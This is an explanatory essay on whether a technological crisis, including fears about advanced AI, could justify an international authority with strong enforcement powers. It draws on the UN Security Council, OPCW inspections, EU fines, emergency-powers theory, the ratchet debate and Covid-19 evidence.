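# Whether a Global Technological Crisis Could Be Used to Justify an International Authority with Unprecedented Enforcement Power

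## What would count as an international authority with unprecedented enforcement power?

An international authority is a body whose decisions bind states even when they have not agreed to each one. Enforcement power is the ability to make states, firms or people comply against their will, through inspection, binding orders, penalties or force. Most international organisations have little of it. They hold meetings, collect figures and publish standards, and leave the rest to governments. Scientists and statesmen proposed stronger bodies after the atomic bomb, and some researchers and politicians now propose them for artificial intelligence (AI), because they fear that a very capable system could cause a disaster no single country could contain.

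Governments often gain power in emergencies, and a few international organisations have too. A technological disaster, or the fear of one, might therefore lead to a world body that people wouldn't accept in calmer times. People disagree about whether to hope for this or dread it. Whether such a body's enforcement power would be unprecedented depends on how it compares with the powers international bodies already have.

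### A ladder of powers

Enforcement powers differ mainly in how free a state is to refuse them. Most of the examples here come from two treaties. The United Nations Charter of 1945 created a General Assembly, in which every member has one vote, and a smaller Security Council, which began with eleven members and now has fifteen. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that states comply. Article IX of the Convention, "Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding", sets out the rules for suspected violations.

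| Power | Existing example | What a state can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | The General Assembly discusses any matter within the Charter and makes recommendations | Everything: recommendations do not bind |
| Reporting | States declare chemical weapons and certain chemical plants to the OPCW | The state owes a report, but writes it itself |
| Inspection by consent | Parties to the Convention arrange a visit among themselves to settle a doubt | Any particular visit |
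| Inspection without a right of refusal | A "challenge inspection" under the Convention | Parts of the site, though not the visit |
| Binding orders | Security Council decisions, which all UN members have agreed to carry out | Nothing in law, a good deal in practice |
| Penalties | The European Union's Court of Justice fines a member state that ignores its judgments | Nothing, short of leaving the Union |
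| Force | The Security Council authorises military action | Sending its own troops |

The order is approximate. A UN member that falls two years behind on its dues loses its vote in the General Assembly, but this penalty is much milder than a foreign inspection of a weapons laboratory.

The wording needs most care on inspections. Most OPCW inspections are routine. States must accept them, but *Three Types of Inspections*, an OPCW fact sheet from October 2014, describes them as cooperative events in which inspectors only check a state's declarations. The OPCW had carried out over 5,500 of these by June 2014. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection at any place in another party's territory, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice to the suspected state. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within 12 hours, and neither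 the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

Even then, the state can negotiate over the site's perimeter for up to 72 hours after the team enters the country, cover up displays, and limit what inspectors test for in their samples. By the date of the fact sheet, seventeen years after the Convention came into force, no state had asked for a challenge inspection. Because the power had never been used, it is weak evidence that a similar power over another technology would work.

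All of these powers rest on a kind of consent, because states chose to join the treaties. With the weaker powers, a government agrees to each act, while with the stronger ones it agreed once, years ago, to whatever the body might later decide. The UN Charter goes slightly beyond consent, since Article 2 requires the UN to ensure that non-members also act on its principles as far as is necessary to maintain peace.

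### The Security Council and the European Union

On paper, the Security Council is the strongest international authority. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then call for provisional measures such as a ceasefire, order measures short of force, and turn to force if it considers those inadequate. The measures short of force include cutting off trade, transport and "other means of communication", which would easily cover data networks. The Charter's general ban on intervening in a country's domestic affairs does not prevent Chapter VII enforcement.

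The threat can also be something other than an invasion. The United Nations' guide *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace* lists terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the dangers that the Security Council has named in general terms, a practice it expanded greatly after 2001. Nothing in the UN Charter would stop the Council from finding that a runaway AI system threatens the peace and ordering every country to shut it down.

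But the Council has no soldiers of its own. The Charter's drafters expected members to sign agreements making forces available to it, but none ever did. The UN has to negotiate for troops each time it needs them, and no state has to send them.

The Security Council also needs the assent of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), any one of which can veto a substantive decision. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts that the Council could not have been created without this power. The great powers argued in 1945 that they could not be expected to take on a duty to act on decisions they had not agreed to. Tom Connally, a US senator, told the delegates in San Francisco that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his own copy.

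The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to April 2026, of which the Soviet Union and Russia cast 156 and the United States 94. Security Council Report found 47 vetoes in the ten years to 2024, up from 36 in the twenty-five years before that. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five countries that hold it.

A dispute over Iran shows how hard it is to design around the Security Council veto. The 2015 nuclear deal contained a "snapback" clause meant to restore UN sanctions automatically if Iran broke the deal, so that no Council member could block them. Russia and China now maintain that the resolution behind the deal expired in October 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. In September 2026, they vetoed a US draft to keep the experts who monitor those sanctions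 in place, although eleven members voted for it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*).

Disagreement can also end a power that already exists. On 30 October 2026 Russia vetoed a US draft on Western Sahara, and a Russian draft to extend the peacekeeping mission there then won only three votes. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, noted that the 35-year-old mission would lose its mandate the next day. The veto can instead prolong measures that have no end date, because lifting them takes a new resolution, which one permanent member can block.

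The European Union (EU) covers fewer countries than the UN but has more power over its members. Its law overrides conflicting national law in its 27 member states, and national courts apply it in ordinary cases, which no UN body can count on. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can search the offices of companies it suspects of breaking competition law and fine them up to a tenth of their worldwide turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can also fine member states. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for ignoring an earlier judgment on asylum. When Hungary did not pay, the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to the country. But the EU has no police force or army to make a member obey, and a member can leave, as the United Kingdom did in 2020.

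An authority would go beyond both if it could bind the five permanent members against their will, or inspect any site in the world on its own initiative without a state being able to block it. It would also do so if it could fine or close companies worldwide, as the Commission can within Europe, or if it commanded its own forces. Its budget and staff size matter much less. A body with one such power over one kind of factory would be less of a break with precedent than one with a general licence to act against dangerous technology.

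### Emergency powers, the state of exception and securitisation

Emergency powers give an executive wider discretion, with weaker checks or rights, on the ground of an exceptional threat. Binder, Cerna and colleagues (2025), in *Human Rights in Times of Emergency*, reviewed three decades of state practice for the International Law Association and found much the same pattern in wars, coups, epidemics and financial crashes. The executive rules by decree, parliament debates little or not at all, and courts delay their review or defer to the executive. After the attempted coup of July 2016, for example, the Turkish government allowed police to hold suspects for up to thirty days without review by a judge. Technological disasters are already among the occasions for using emergency powers. Some governments take these powers without ever declaring an emergency. When governments later give back only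 some of the powers, the pattern is usually called a ratchet.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later defended the Nazi dictatorship, wrote in *Political Theology* (1922), "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." The exception is a condition in which the normal constitutional order does not apply. Schmitt thought that no rule written beforehand could handle a true emergency, so the sovereign was whoever could suspend the law and enforce the suspension. Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, argued instead in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) that democracies need concentrated power in a grave crisis and can survive it if conditions set in advance limit that power. His conditions included that the person who receives the power should not be the one who declares the emergency, and that the grant should provide for its own end.

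Neither man was writing about international organisations, and the idea changes when scholars apply it to them. In *Emergency Politics After Globalization* (Heupel, Koenig-Archibugi and colleagues, 2021), Jens Steffek points out that Schmitt's sovereign could coerce and if necessary kill, which no international organisation can do in its own right. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, a political scientist who has written a book on the emergency powers of such organisations, says their authority depends on recognition and acquiescence, often with no means of enforcement behind it. They can still break rules in the name of urgency, but they need governments to go along with it.

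Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A speaker names the threat and what it endangers, and securitisation succeeds only if the audience accepts the claim. The theory is useful for tracing how an issue such as migration turns from a matter of policy into a matter of national survival. But it can't be used to judge whether a threat is real, since an astronomer who correctly warns of an approaching asteroid is also securitising an issue.

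### Justification, opportunity and pretext

A crisis can contribute to a grant of power in several ways. It serves as a justification when it gives an actual reason for the power. Germany's response to Covid-19 is a fair example. Astrid Séville, another contributor to Heupel and colleagues, notes that the restrictions remained based on existing infectious disease law, and that courts reviewed them and sometimes struck them down.

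A crisis is an opportunity when it lets people achieve something they already wanted. Jonathan White, who studies emergency rule in the EU, argues that during much of the Union's recent history, politicians and officials used crises to entrench a programme that had hardly changed. Taking such an opportunity is not dishonest in itself. A safety engineer who has asked for sprinklers for ten years and gets them after a fire has also used an opportunity.

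A pretext is a stated reason that is not the real one, or that does not support the powers taken. In 2009 the authorities who had just ousted President Zelaya of Honduras announced that they would suspend constitutional guarantees and deploy the army "to maintain the order and security of the Republic". They had caused much of the disorder themselves. A stated reason may meet only one part of this definition, as when someone with a hidden motive gives a good argument or someone sincere gives a bad one.

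France and Germany faced the same virus in 2020, and both governments clearly feared it. Yet Binder and colleagues found little judicial control over the French declaration of a health emergency. No one referred the statute to the Constitutional Council before it took effect, and judges ruled on constitutional questions about it only months later. The German courts showed that the danger, though real, did not justify that gap. Even sincere fear of a grave threat is not enough to justify giving a body a particular power. One must also show that the power would reduce the threat, that a lesser power would not do, and that the gain outweighs the harm the power could cause. Lawyers call this test proportionality.

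### Three separate questions

People who argue about world government tend to shift between three questions: whether a technological crisis would produce an authority of this kind, whether the reasons for it would be sincere and sufficient, and whether the result would be good. Proof that the great powers would never agree to such an authority doesn't settle whether they should. Evidence that a company or an official stands to gain from a proposal is relevant to whether the reasons for it are sincere, but the danger may still exist.

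A strong case for enforcement has not always led the Security Council to act, or to act without serious harm to civilians. Many governments thought the case for action in Syria was overwhelming, but the Council never granted the power to take it. Security Council Report counts 18 vetoed draft resolutions on the country since 2011, and Russia voted against all of them. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the case for action was about as strong as such cases get, and the Council imposed a near-total trade embargo. Iraqi civilians then suffered much of the harm for over a decade, and the Council has since moved towards sanctions aimed at particular people and goods.

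The UN Security Council created the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia under Chapter VII in 1993. Critics at the time suspected, with some reason, that governments backed it because they did not want to send troops. The tribunal still indicted 161 people, including a former head of state.

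## Do national governments keep the powers they take in emergencies?

National governments keep some emergency powers and give up others. They have dealt with far more emergencies than international organisations have, so their record is the best guide to whether power taken in a crisis outlasts it. The best-known account is the economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US government grew from the 1890s onwards. Few of his critics deny that it grew, but they doubt that crises were the reason.

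### Higgs's ratchet

Higgs divides a crisis into five phases. In the first, before the crisis begins, government grows at its ordinary pace. In the second, war or depression comes, the public demands action, and the government takes on new tasks. Taxes high enough to pay for all of them would be unpopular, so it also imposes measures such as conscription, rationing and price controls, whose burden is harder to see. In the third, the new agencies are at full strength, and officials, firms and unions learn how to benefit from them. In the fourth, the crisis ends and the government drops many of its controls. In the fifth, life is normal again, but the government does more than it would have done without the crisis.

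In that last phase, the government's size is compared with the size it would have reached on its earlier path. A government that was already growing will be larger after a war than before it, so greater size alone is not evidence of a ratchet.

A crisis does not set off this sequence by itself. During the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland defended the gold standard and refused federal relief for the unemployed. Higgs attributes this to ideology, because most influential Americans then thought the government should not provide such help. Beliefs also matter after a crisis. Higgs writes in an entry for Econlib, an online economics library, that many Americans who opposed big government as late as 1930 changed their minds during fifteen years of depression and war. The Employment Act of 1946 then committed the federal government to managing the economy in peacetime.

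Higgs also emphasizes the role of opportunists, people inside and outside government who use a crisis to get something they want. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, Higgs (2009) even claims that their actions create the ratchet. Eleven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Hanke and Higgs (2001) warned in *Wake Up to the Law of the Ratchet* that opportunists were already exploiting the crisis. An official who has wanted a surveillance law for years and a contractor who wants to keep a wartime subsidy both help make emergency measures permanent, whatever they believe about the danger.

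### The First World War in figures

The First World War is a useful example because US government spending had hardly changed as a share of GDP for decades beforehand. It was 7.3 per cent around 1870 and 7.5 per cent in 1913, according to figures Econlib reproduces. It rose to 12.1 per cent by 1920 and, after the New Deal, to 19.7 per cent by 1937.

The federal budget's historical tables show that the US government spent $713 million in 1916, $18.5 billion in 1919 and $2.9 billion in 1927. Spending had grown by about 2 per cent a year between 1901 and 1916, and at that rate it would have reached about $0.9 billion by 1927. Adjusting for the rise in consumer prices of about 60 per cent between 1916 and 1927 gives a generous estimate of $1.4 billion for the pre-war path. Actual spending was about twice that. This is the ratchet's typical pattern, in which spending spikes, falls steeply and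 then settles well above its old path.

But more than half of the excess was interest payments on the public debt. These payments rose from $23 million in 1916 to nearly $800 million in 1927, but they went to bondholders for a past war and gave the government no new control over anyone.

Figures from other countries give Higgs's argument mixed support. Between 1913 and 1920, government spending rose from 12.7 to 26.2 per cent of GDP in the United Kingdom, which fought in the First World War, but only from 10.4 to 10.9 per cent in neutral Sweden. That fits Higgs's argument well. But Sweden also stayed out of the Second World War, and by 1960 its government was spending almost as large a share of GDP as Britain's. By 1996 Sweden's share was 64.1 per cent, the highest of the seventeen rich countries compared. The wars may have affected the timing of government growth more than its eventual extent.

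Higgs thinks economists who rely on budget figures have misread him. In History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008), he argues that the ratchet effect concerns the scope and power of government as well as its budget. His example is the lawyers and academics who worked under Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. They went home with contacts and a taste for power, and shaped American foreign policy for decades.

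This is a fair answer, but a claim about attitudes and contacts is much harder to refute than one about budgets. Laws are easier to trace, and they can preserve emergency powers that would not appear in spending figures at all. The War Industries Board, which had directed American factories, closed within two months of the armistice. But the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 remained law, and in March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt cited it when he shut every bank in the country.

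### Tests across countries

*Crises and government* (2018) compares countries because one country's history isn't enough to separate the effect of a crisis from everything else happening at the time. It estimates how crises were associated with changes in the size and scope of government over five and ten years. Currency crises were associated with larger government after five years, and with a greater increase after ten. If governments usually shrank back once a crisis had passed, the ten-year increase should have been smaller than the five-year one.

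The result is an association, and the chapter itself notes that it may not be causal. Bad government may both wreck a country's currency and increase state spending. A currency crisis is also not much like a war or an industrial disaster, so the finding supports Higgs only modestly.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracies were 75 per cent more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. It's uncertain whether the emergencies caused the erosion, since leaders who already mean to weaken their parliaments have a motive to declare emergencies, and countries that declare them are often in trouble anyway. The finding is still a reason for caution in granting emergency powers, because it's hard to know in advance whether the leader asking for them means to weaken parliament.

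*The Independent Review*, which Higgs edited for many years, published a set of papers on the ratchet in 2025. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) introduces them. The papers mostly apply Higgs's model to new cases and do not test it against rival explanations.

In the most relevant paper, on nuclear weapons, Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that one crisis can follow another before government has had time to shrink. Fear of a German bomb started the American programme, and fear of the Soviet Union then kept it growing. They use ideology to explain why the United States has not used the weapons since 1945 and why arsenals began to shrink in the mid-1960s. The American stockpile did fall, from over 31,000 warheads in 1967 to under 4,000. But if ideology can explain both the growth and the decline, it is hard to think of an outcome that would count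 against their model.

Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm describe a similar pattern between the United States and China since the 1970s. Each government treats the other's expansion as a crisis and expands in turn, so neither gets the quiet years in which controls usually lapse. Elisha Denkyirah and Raymond March suggest that a ratchet may also be forming around Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines, because federal funding for the vaccines continued after the emergency. That judgement may have been premature, since in August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of vaccine projects that used the same mRNA technology as the main Covid-19 vaccines.

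Hall and Yonk also give figures that a theory based on wars doesn't easily explain. Federal employment rose from 1.9 million in 1950 to 3 million in 2024, more slowly than the American population. State employment rose from 1.1 million in 1955 to 5.4 million, and local employment from 3.5 million to nearly 15 million, even though these governments run schools, hospitals and police forces and don't fight wars. However, the *Federal Register*, in which the federal government publishes its rules, grew from about 9,500 pages in 1950 to over 90,000 in 2023. Page counts are a crude measure, but they support Higgs's point that a government can extend its reach without hiring many more people.

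### Covid-19

The pandemic comes closer to a controlled comparison because nearly every government faced the same threat within a few weeks. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg followed 144 countries from March 2020 to June 2021 and scored each on seven kinds of violations of democratic standards, including discrimination, limits on the legislature, restrictions on the media and emergency measures with no time limit.

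Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021) found that violations declined. The number of countries with major violations fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later, and the number with none rose from 17 to 34. Most of the drop in major violations came by the end of 2020, when 20 countries still had them. Even among democracies, 35 had moderate or major violations at some point.

These scores measure how governments behaved, not what they were legally able to do, and a government can stop abusing a power but still keep it. Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues also explain in *Pandemic Backsliding* that coders chose the milder score when in doubt, so the true number of violations may be higher. The data end in June 2021, while the pandemic was still under way, so they can't show which powers remained afterwards. One warning sign is that 31 per cent of countries had emergency measures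 without a time limit, according to a V-Dem figure quoted by AIER, a free-market research institute.

The state of a country's institutions before the emergency mattered a good deal. International IDEA's *Taking Stock of Global Democratic Trends Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports worrying measures in 43 per cent of democracies and 90 per cent of non-democracies. More than two-thirds of the democracies with such measures were already weak or in decline.

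Courts also restrained some governments during the pandemic but not others. Kolvani and colleagues describe how Malawi's courts blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature, and how Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister had dissolved parliament illegally, after which parliament went back to work. In El Salvador, judges ruled against President Nayib Bukele three times over arbitrary arrests and detentions. He defied them, and in May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of the judges involved. Four months later, their replacements ruled that he could run for a second consecutive term. This lasting change came from removing the judges who could have ended the Covid-19 measures, and had little to do with the measures themselves.

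Many of the powers that governments took during the pandemic lapsed. Governments lifted their lockdowns. Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it, and the United States ended its national emergency in April 2023. But in May 2022, days before Hungary's pandemic emergency was due to end, Viktor Orbán's government declared a new one because of the war in Ukraine, which let it keep ruling by decree.

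### The case against the ratchet

In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule deny that emergencies work like a ratchet. They were answering civil libertarians who wanted judges to be stricter with the executive after 11 September. These civil libertarians feared a narrower ratchet than Higgs's. They thought that each emergency weakens constitutional protections, the country restores them only in part, and executive power grows from one emergency to the next.

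Posner and Vermeule argue that the ratchet theory, which holds that emergency powers expand but don't contract, lacks a mechanism that would prevent their reversal. They consider institutional and psychological explanations, such as court rulings becoming precedents and citizens getting used to having less freedom. But later judges can confine a wartime ruling to wartime, legislatures can repeal laws, and people who dislike a power can organise just as its beneficiaries can. According to the Washington Examiner's *Executive Action*, Posner and Vermeule think emergencies decay because the American constitutional system "won't tolerate unconstrained power for long periods".

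Critics of the ratchet theory, which holds that emergency powers become permanent, also find it implausible that people would make the same mistake in every crisis. If these powers always became permanent, legislators and voters would learn this, and would then refuse them or insist on an end date.

Posner and Vermeule find it more plausible that executive power grew over the long term because of changes in technology and population than because of a ratchet. Sweden's spending and the growth of American local government both fit this view. They add that believers in the ratchet overlook opposing trends, such as the growth of individual rights.

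By the same logic, one could argue for a ratchet towards liberty, in which people recoil from what their government did and protect themselves better next time. The United States, for example, interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the Second World War, most of them citizens. In 1971 Congress barred the detention of citizens except under an act of Congress, and in 1988 it apologised and paid survivors $20,000 each. Posner and Vermeule reject this optimistic ratchet too. History has examples of both, which is a good reason not to treat either as a general rule.

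Their last objection is that even if the ratchet exists, it may do good, because the situation before the emergency may have deserved to change.

In *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, Vermeule (2008) examined three laws passed after terrorist attacks and found that in each case the executive got much less than it requested. The day after the attacks of 11 September, the White House asked for authority to use force to pre-empt any future "terrorism or aggression". Two days later Congress passed a version limited to those responsible for the attacks and those who harboured them, and refused to add the words "in the United States", which would have allowed military action at home. The administration's draft of the Patriot Act let the attorney general detain foreigners indefinitely without judicial review, but the final law allowed detention for only seven days, with judicial review.

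In Britain, Tony Blair's government tried to raise the limit on holding terrorism suspects from fourteen days to ninety. Parliament refused and settled on twenty-eight.

Technological accidents may not lead to sweeping laws either. Vermeule cites Matthew Kahn's study of congressional votes after environmental disasters, including Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal. Legislators were less likely to support bills tied to a prominent disaster, partly because those bills were apparently extreme.

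### Replies from Tushnet and Cole

Mark Tushnet, another law professor, agrees that the evidence for the ratchet is weak. His *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004) offers a different explanation for bad emergency laws. Some officials always want more control over the population, but in normal times they face too much opposition to get it. An emergency weakens that opposition, so they can use public fear to pass what they already wanted, and they are likely to exaggerate the threat to do so.

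This explanation doesn't require panic, or anything that prevents powers from shrinking after a crisis. It also gives a practical test: did the proposal exist before the crisis that supposedly made it necessary? If it did, it may still be a good proposal, but the crisis can't be the whole reason for it.

Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, accept that emergencies make more things politically possible, but reply that many of those things were good. The Civil War led to the emancipation of the slaves, the Depression led to social security, and wars have often widened the right to vote. Posner and Vermeule see no reason to think politicians are more cynical in an emergency than at other times. Their argument answers the claim that emergency laws are always bad, but it doesn't show that these laws are reversed once the emergency ends, and their best examples are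 changes that lasted.

David Cole, of Georgetown University, is more worried about whom emergency powers harm. In *Enemy Aliens* (2003), he argues that governments first take these powers over foreigners, who can't vote, and later extend them to citizens. The wartime internment followed this course, since the government had been able to detain enemy nationals since 1798 and now detained citizens too. If Cole is right, Posner and Vermeule's point about rational consent is much weaker, because the people who agree to the powers don't expect to suffer from them.

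Cole thinks the damage can be temporary. In *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003), he argues that courts often act too late to help in the current crisis but can set limits for the next one. During the First World War, the government imprisoned Eugene Debs, a socialist leader, for a speech against the war. Supreme Court rulings since then, especially one in 1969, would make that conviction impossible today. In Cole's account, governments lose emergency powers partly because judges and protesters push back, which is a reason for judges to defer less than Posner and Vermeule would like.

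Posner and Vermeule are right that emergency powers do not become permanent as a general rule. But some places do have the kind of mechanism they ask for, one that makes these powers hard to remove. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to end a national emergency only by a measure that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and Congress failed to override him. A president can take emergency powers alone, but Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses to remove them against his will.

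### Which powers last

Cases from the United States and Europe suggest that the kind of power matters more than the size of the crisis.

| Emergency measure | What happened later |
|---|---|
| Government control of the railways (US, 1917) | The owners got them back in 1920, under stricter regulation |
| Espionage Act (US, 1917) | Still in force, and prosecutors use it against people who leak secrets |
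| Sedition Act, against disloyal speech (US, 1918) | Congress repealed it within three years |
| Food rationing and general price controls (US, 1942) | Ended by 1947, though President Nixon brought price controls back in 1971 |
| Employers withhold income tax from wages (US, 1943) | Still how most Americans pay |
| Department of Homeland Security (US, 2002) | Still exists, with over 200,000 employees |
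| Police searches and house arrest without a judge's prior approval (France, 2015) | The emergency ended in 2017, but a new law kept milder versions |

The powers that lapsed mostly burdened millions of people visibly. Rationing, lockdowns and seized industries are expensive to run and annoying to live with, so politicians gain by ending them. The powers that lasted are cheaper and less noticeable, and someone usually has an interest in keeping them. An agency's staff, for example, have reason to defend its budget. A statute stays in force unless someone makes the effort to repeal it, and a government can find a new use for it after years of disuse.

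Surveillance is especially likely to last, because people who don't know that the government is watching them can't complain about it. The Patriot Act shows how slowly governments give up surveillance powers. House Republicans insisted, over the White House's objections, that many of its more controversial provisions expire at the end of 2005. As Vermeule notes, Congress then made most of them permanent and gave two a new expiry date. The government relied on one of those two to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, after National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden revealed it. It let both provisions lapse in 2020.

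An expiry date makes legislators decide again whether to keep a power. Britain's twenty-eight-day limit for holding terrorism suspects needed Parliament's approval every year, and in January 2011 a new government let it fall back to fourteen days.

Courts can also end emergency powers. In 1921 the US Supreme Court upheld emergency rent control in Washington, DC. Three years later Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that such a law could cease to operate once the emergency had passed. Vermeule, in *Holmes on emergencies*, calls this "ex post sunsetting", meaning that judges supply an expiry date afterwards. Rent control in New York City, which dates from the Second World War, has lasted longer. The city council still declares a housing emergency every three years, and tenants who benefit from the controls vote in its elections.

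A body that supervised a dangerous technology would mostly license a few firms, inspect their sites and keep records. Few people would notice these powers day to day, and the inspectors' jobs would depend on them. If national experience is any guide, such powers would be more likely to outlast the crisis than a general ban that directly affected millions of people.

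## When have international organisations gained power in a crisis, and kept it?

International organisations have gained power in at least three crises since 2001: the terrorist attacks of 11 September, the SARS epidemic of 2003 and the euro crisis that began in 2010. They kept some of these powers and lost or softened others. Christian Kreuder-Sonnen, who has compared these crises most closely, draws on six cases at three organisations. He thinks such powers last when people come to see them as proportionate to the danger. Events at the World Health Organization (WHO) since Covid-19 suggest that the wishes of powerful states matter at least as much.

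### Authority leaps and mission creep

When international organisations grow without anyone formally enlarging them, scholars call it mission creep. Some argue that because members can't watch everything an organisation does, it can use vague wording in its founding treaty to take on small extra tasks they might not want. Others blame bureaucratic culture, because officials tend to define problems in ways that require their own organisation to do more. In both explanations, the growth is slow and hard to notice.

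Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, argues that the European Central Bank took on a new role abruptly and publicly during the euro crisis. It had to act in public because its promises could calm the bond markets only if investors heard them. Most euro governments, including Germany's, supported the bank behind the scenes, so it wasn't escaping its members' control.

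He calls this an authority leap, an abrupt and informal expansion of an organisation's powers in a crisis, made without first amending its treaty. The organisation takes over functions that belong to another body, as when an executive starts to make laws. It also reduces the rights of the states or individuals it governs, and it justifies these changes as necessary. The definition doesn't require the emergency to be real, so it covers both honest responses and pretexts.

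Kreuder-Sonnen thinks a leap in an international organisation's power needs at least the silent consent of its most powerful members. Those states may act through a body they control, such as the Security Council. They may also get a supposedly independent body to impose their wishes on others, or let it act on its own initiative when this does little harm to their interests.

### Why some powers last

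Kreuder-Sonnen's article and his book, *Emergency Powers of International Organizations*, both published in 2019, differ in emphasis. The article stresses that emergency powers tend to become normal, and he thinks this tendency may be even stronger in international organisations than in states. The countries that benefit from a new power usually have the most influence, so they can block attempts to reverse it. Changing a treaty often takes unanimity, which makes existing arrangements hard to undo. International law is also easy to reinterpret, and a breach that enough states tolerate becomes a precedent.

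These reasons explain why powers last, but not why organisations sometimes give them up. In all three of the article's cases, the powers moved towards permanence. Kreuder-Sonnen chose these cases to show that the pattern occurs in very different organisations, and he describes it as likely rather than certain.

The book examines why outcomes vary. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, a summary its author wrote for E-International Relations, describes a contest that begins once an organisation has taken on new power. States and officials who gained from the power want to keep it, and those who lost want it reversed. Both sides try to persuade a wider audience. If the opponents win the argument, the organisation has to make concessions, because its authority depends on people accepting it.

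Supporters and opponents of an emergency power argue about whether it is proportionate. People are more likely to believe that the power is necessary if the crisis seems severe and ongoing, and that it works if they can see results. Opponents are most likely to succeed when the power is intrusive, especially when it violates widely recognised individual rights.

Kreuder-Sonnen's theory predicts a ratchet, in which an organisation keeps its emergency powers, when fear persists, the measures seem to work and the burden falls on something abstract, such as state sovereignty. It predicts a rollback when fear has faded, results are poor and particular people suffer. Because the theory is about what people believe, a useless power could last if enough people thought it worked. National governments followed a similar pattern in one respect, mostly giving up the powers that visibly burdened people.

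### The Security Council's laws and blacklists

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, without a public debate. Until then, the Council had mostly used Chapter VII against specific threats, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Resolution 1373 ordered every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze suspects' assets and tighten border controls. It was in effect a law for all states, because it named no country and had no end date.

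Parts of it came from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing that only a minority of UN members had ratified. The Council thus bound all members to rules that most of them had not yet accepted. Kreuder-Sonnen quotes Andrés Franco, then Colombia's deputy ambassador to the UN: "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?"

Governments had more time to object in 2004, when the UN Security Council was preparing Resolution 1540, which requires all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. Brazil, India, Pakistan and many other states argued that the UN Charter gave the Council no power to legislate, and that one body should not both make rules and enforce them. Supporters replied that terrorists armed with such weapons were the greatest danger to mankind, and dismissed the objections as "legal niceties". The Council adopted the resolution with few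 changes. When it passed a similar law in 2014 about foreigners who travel to fight for Islamic State, hardly any government objected.

Monika Heupel thinks persuasion was only part of the reason. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 worked to make it seem ordinary. It asked for reports like those governments already send to human rights bodies, put states in touch with organisations that could help them, and invited academics to take part in its reviews. The Council also refrained from punishing states that ignored the resolution, some of which went years without sending a report that was due within six months.

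Resolution 1540 is a weak precedent for an authority with real enforcement power. States may have accepted the Security Council's new power partly because they faced little penalty for disobeying.

Heupel also warns against exaggerating how normal this power has become. The Council has legislated only on terrorism in general, weapons of mass destruction and foreign fighters. She describes the power as a "reservoir in waiting" that the permanent members could use again if their interests coincided. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic they did not, and the Council took until July 2020 just to call for a ceasefire in the world's wars, because the United States and China disagreed over whether the text should mention the WHO.

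The UN Security Council began blacklisting people linked to the Taliban and al-Qaeda before the September 11 attacks, and extended the list worldwide after them. States had to freeze listed people's assets and stop them from travelling. The Council gave those people no hearing and no court to appeal to. In 2009 a Canadian judge compared one listed man's position to that of the accused in Kafka's *The Trial*.

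Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN Security Council had put on its sanctions list in October 2001, went to court against the EU rules that froze his money. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rules as they applied to him because they violated his fundamental rights. The Court had no jurisdiction over the Security Council, but its ruling meant that European governments might be unable to obey both the Council and EU law.

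The Council responded in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal from the list. Since 2011, the Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless every member of the sanctions committee rejects it or one member refers the case to the full Council. The committee took Kadi off the list in October 2012, after such a review.

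This was a partial rollback. The list still exists, and the Ombudsperson deals only with people listed for links to al-Qaeda or Islamic State. People under the Council's other sanctions have no equivalent office.

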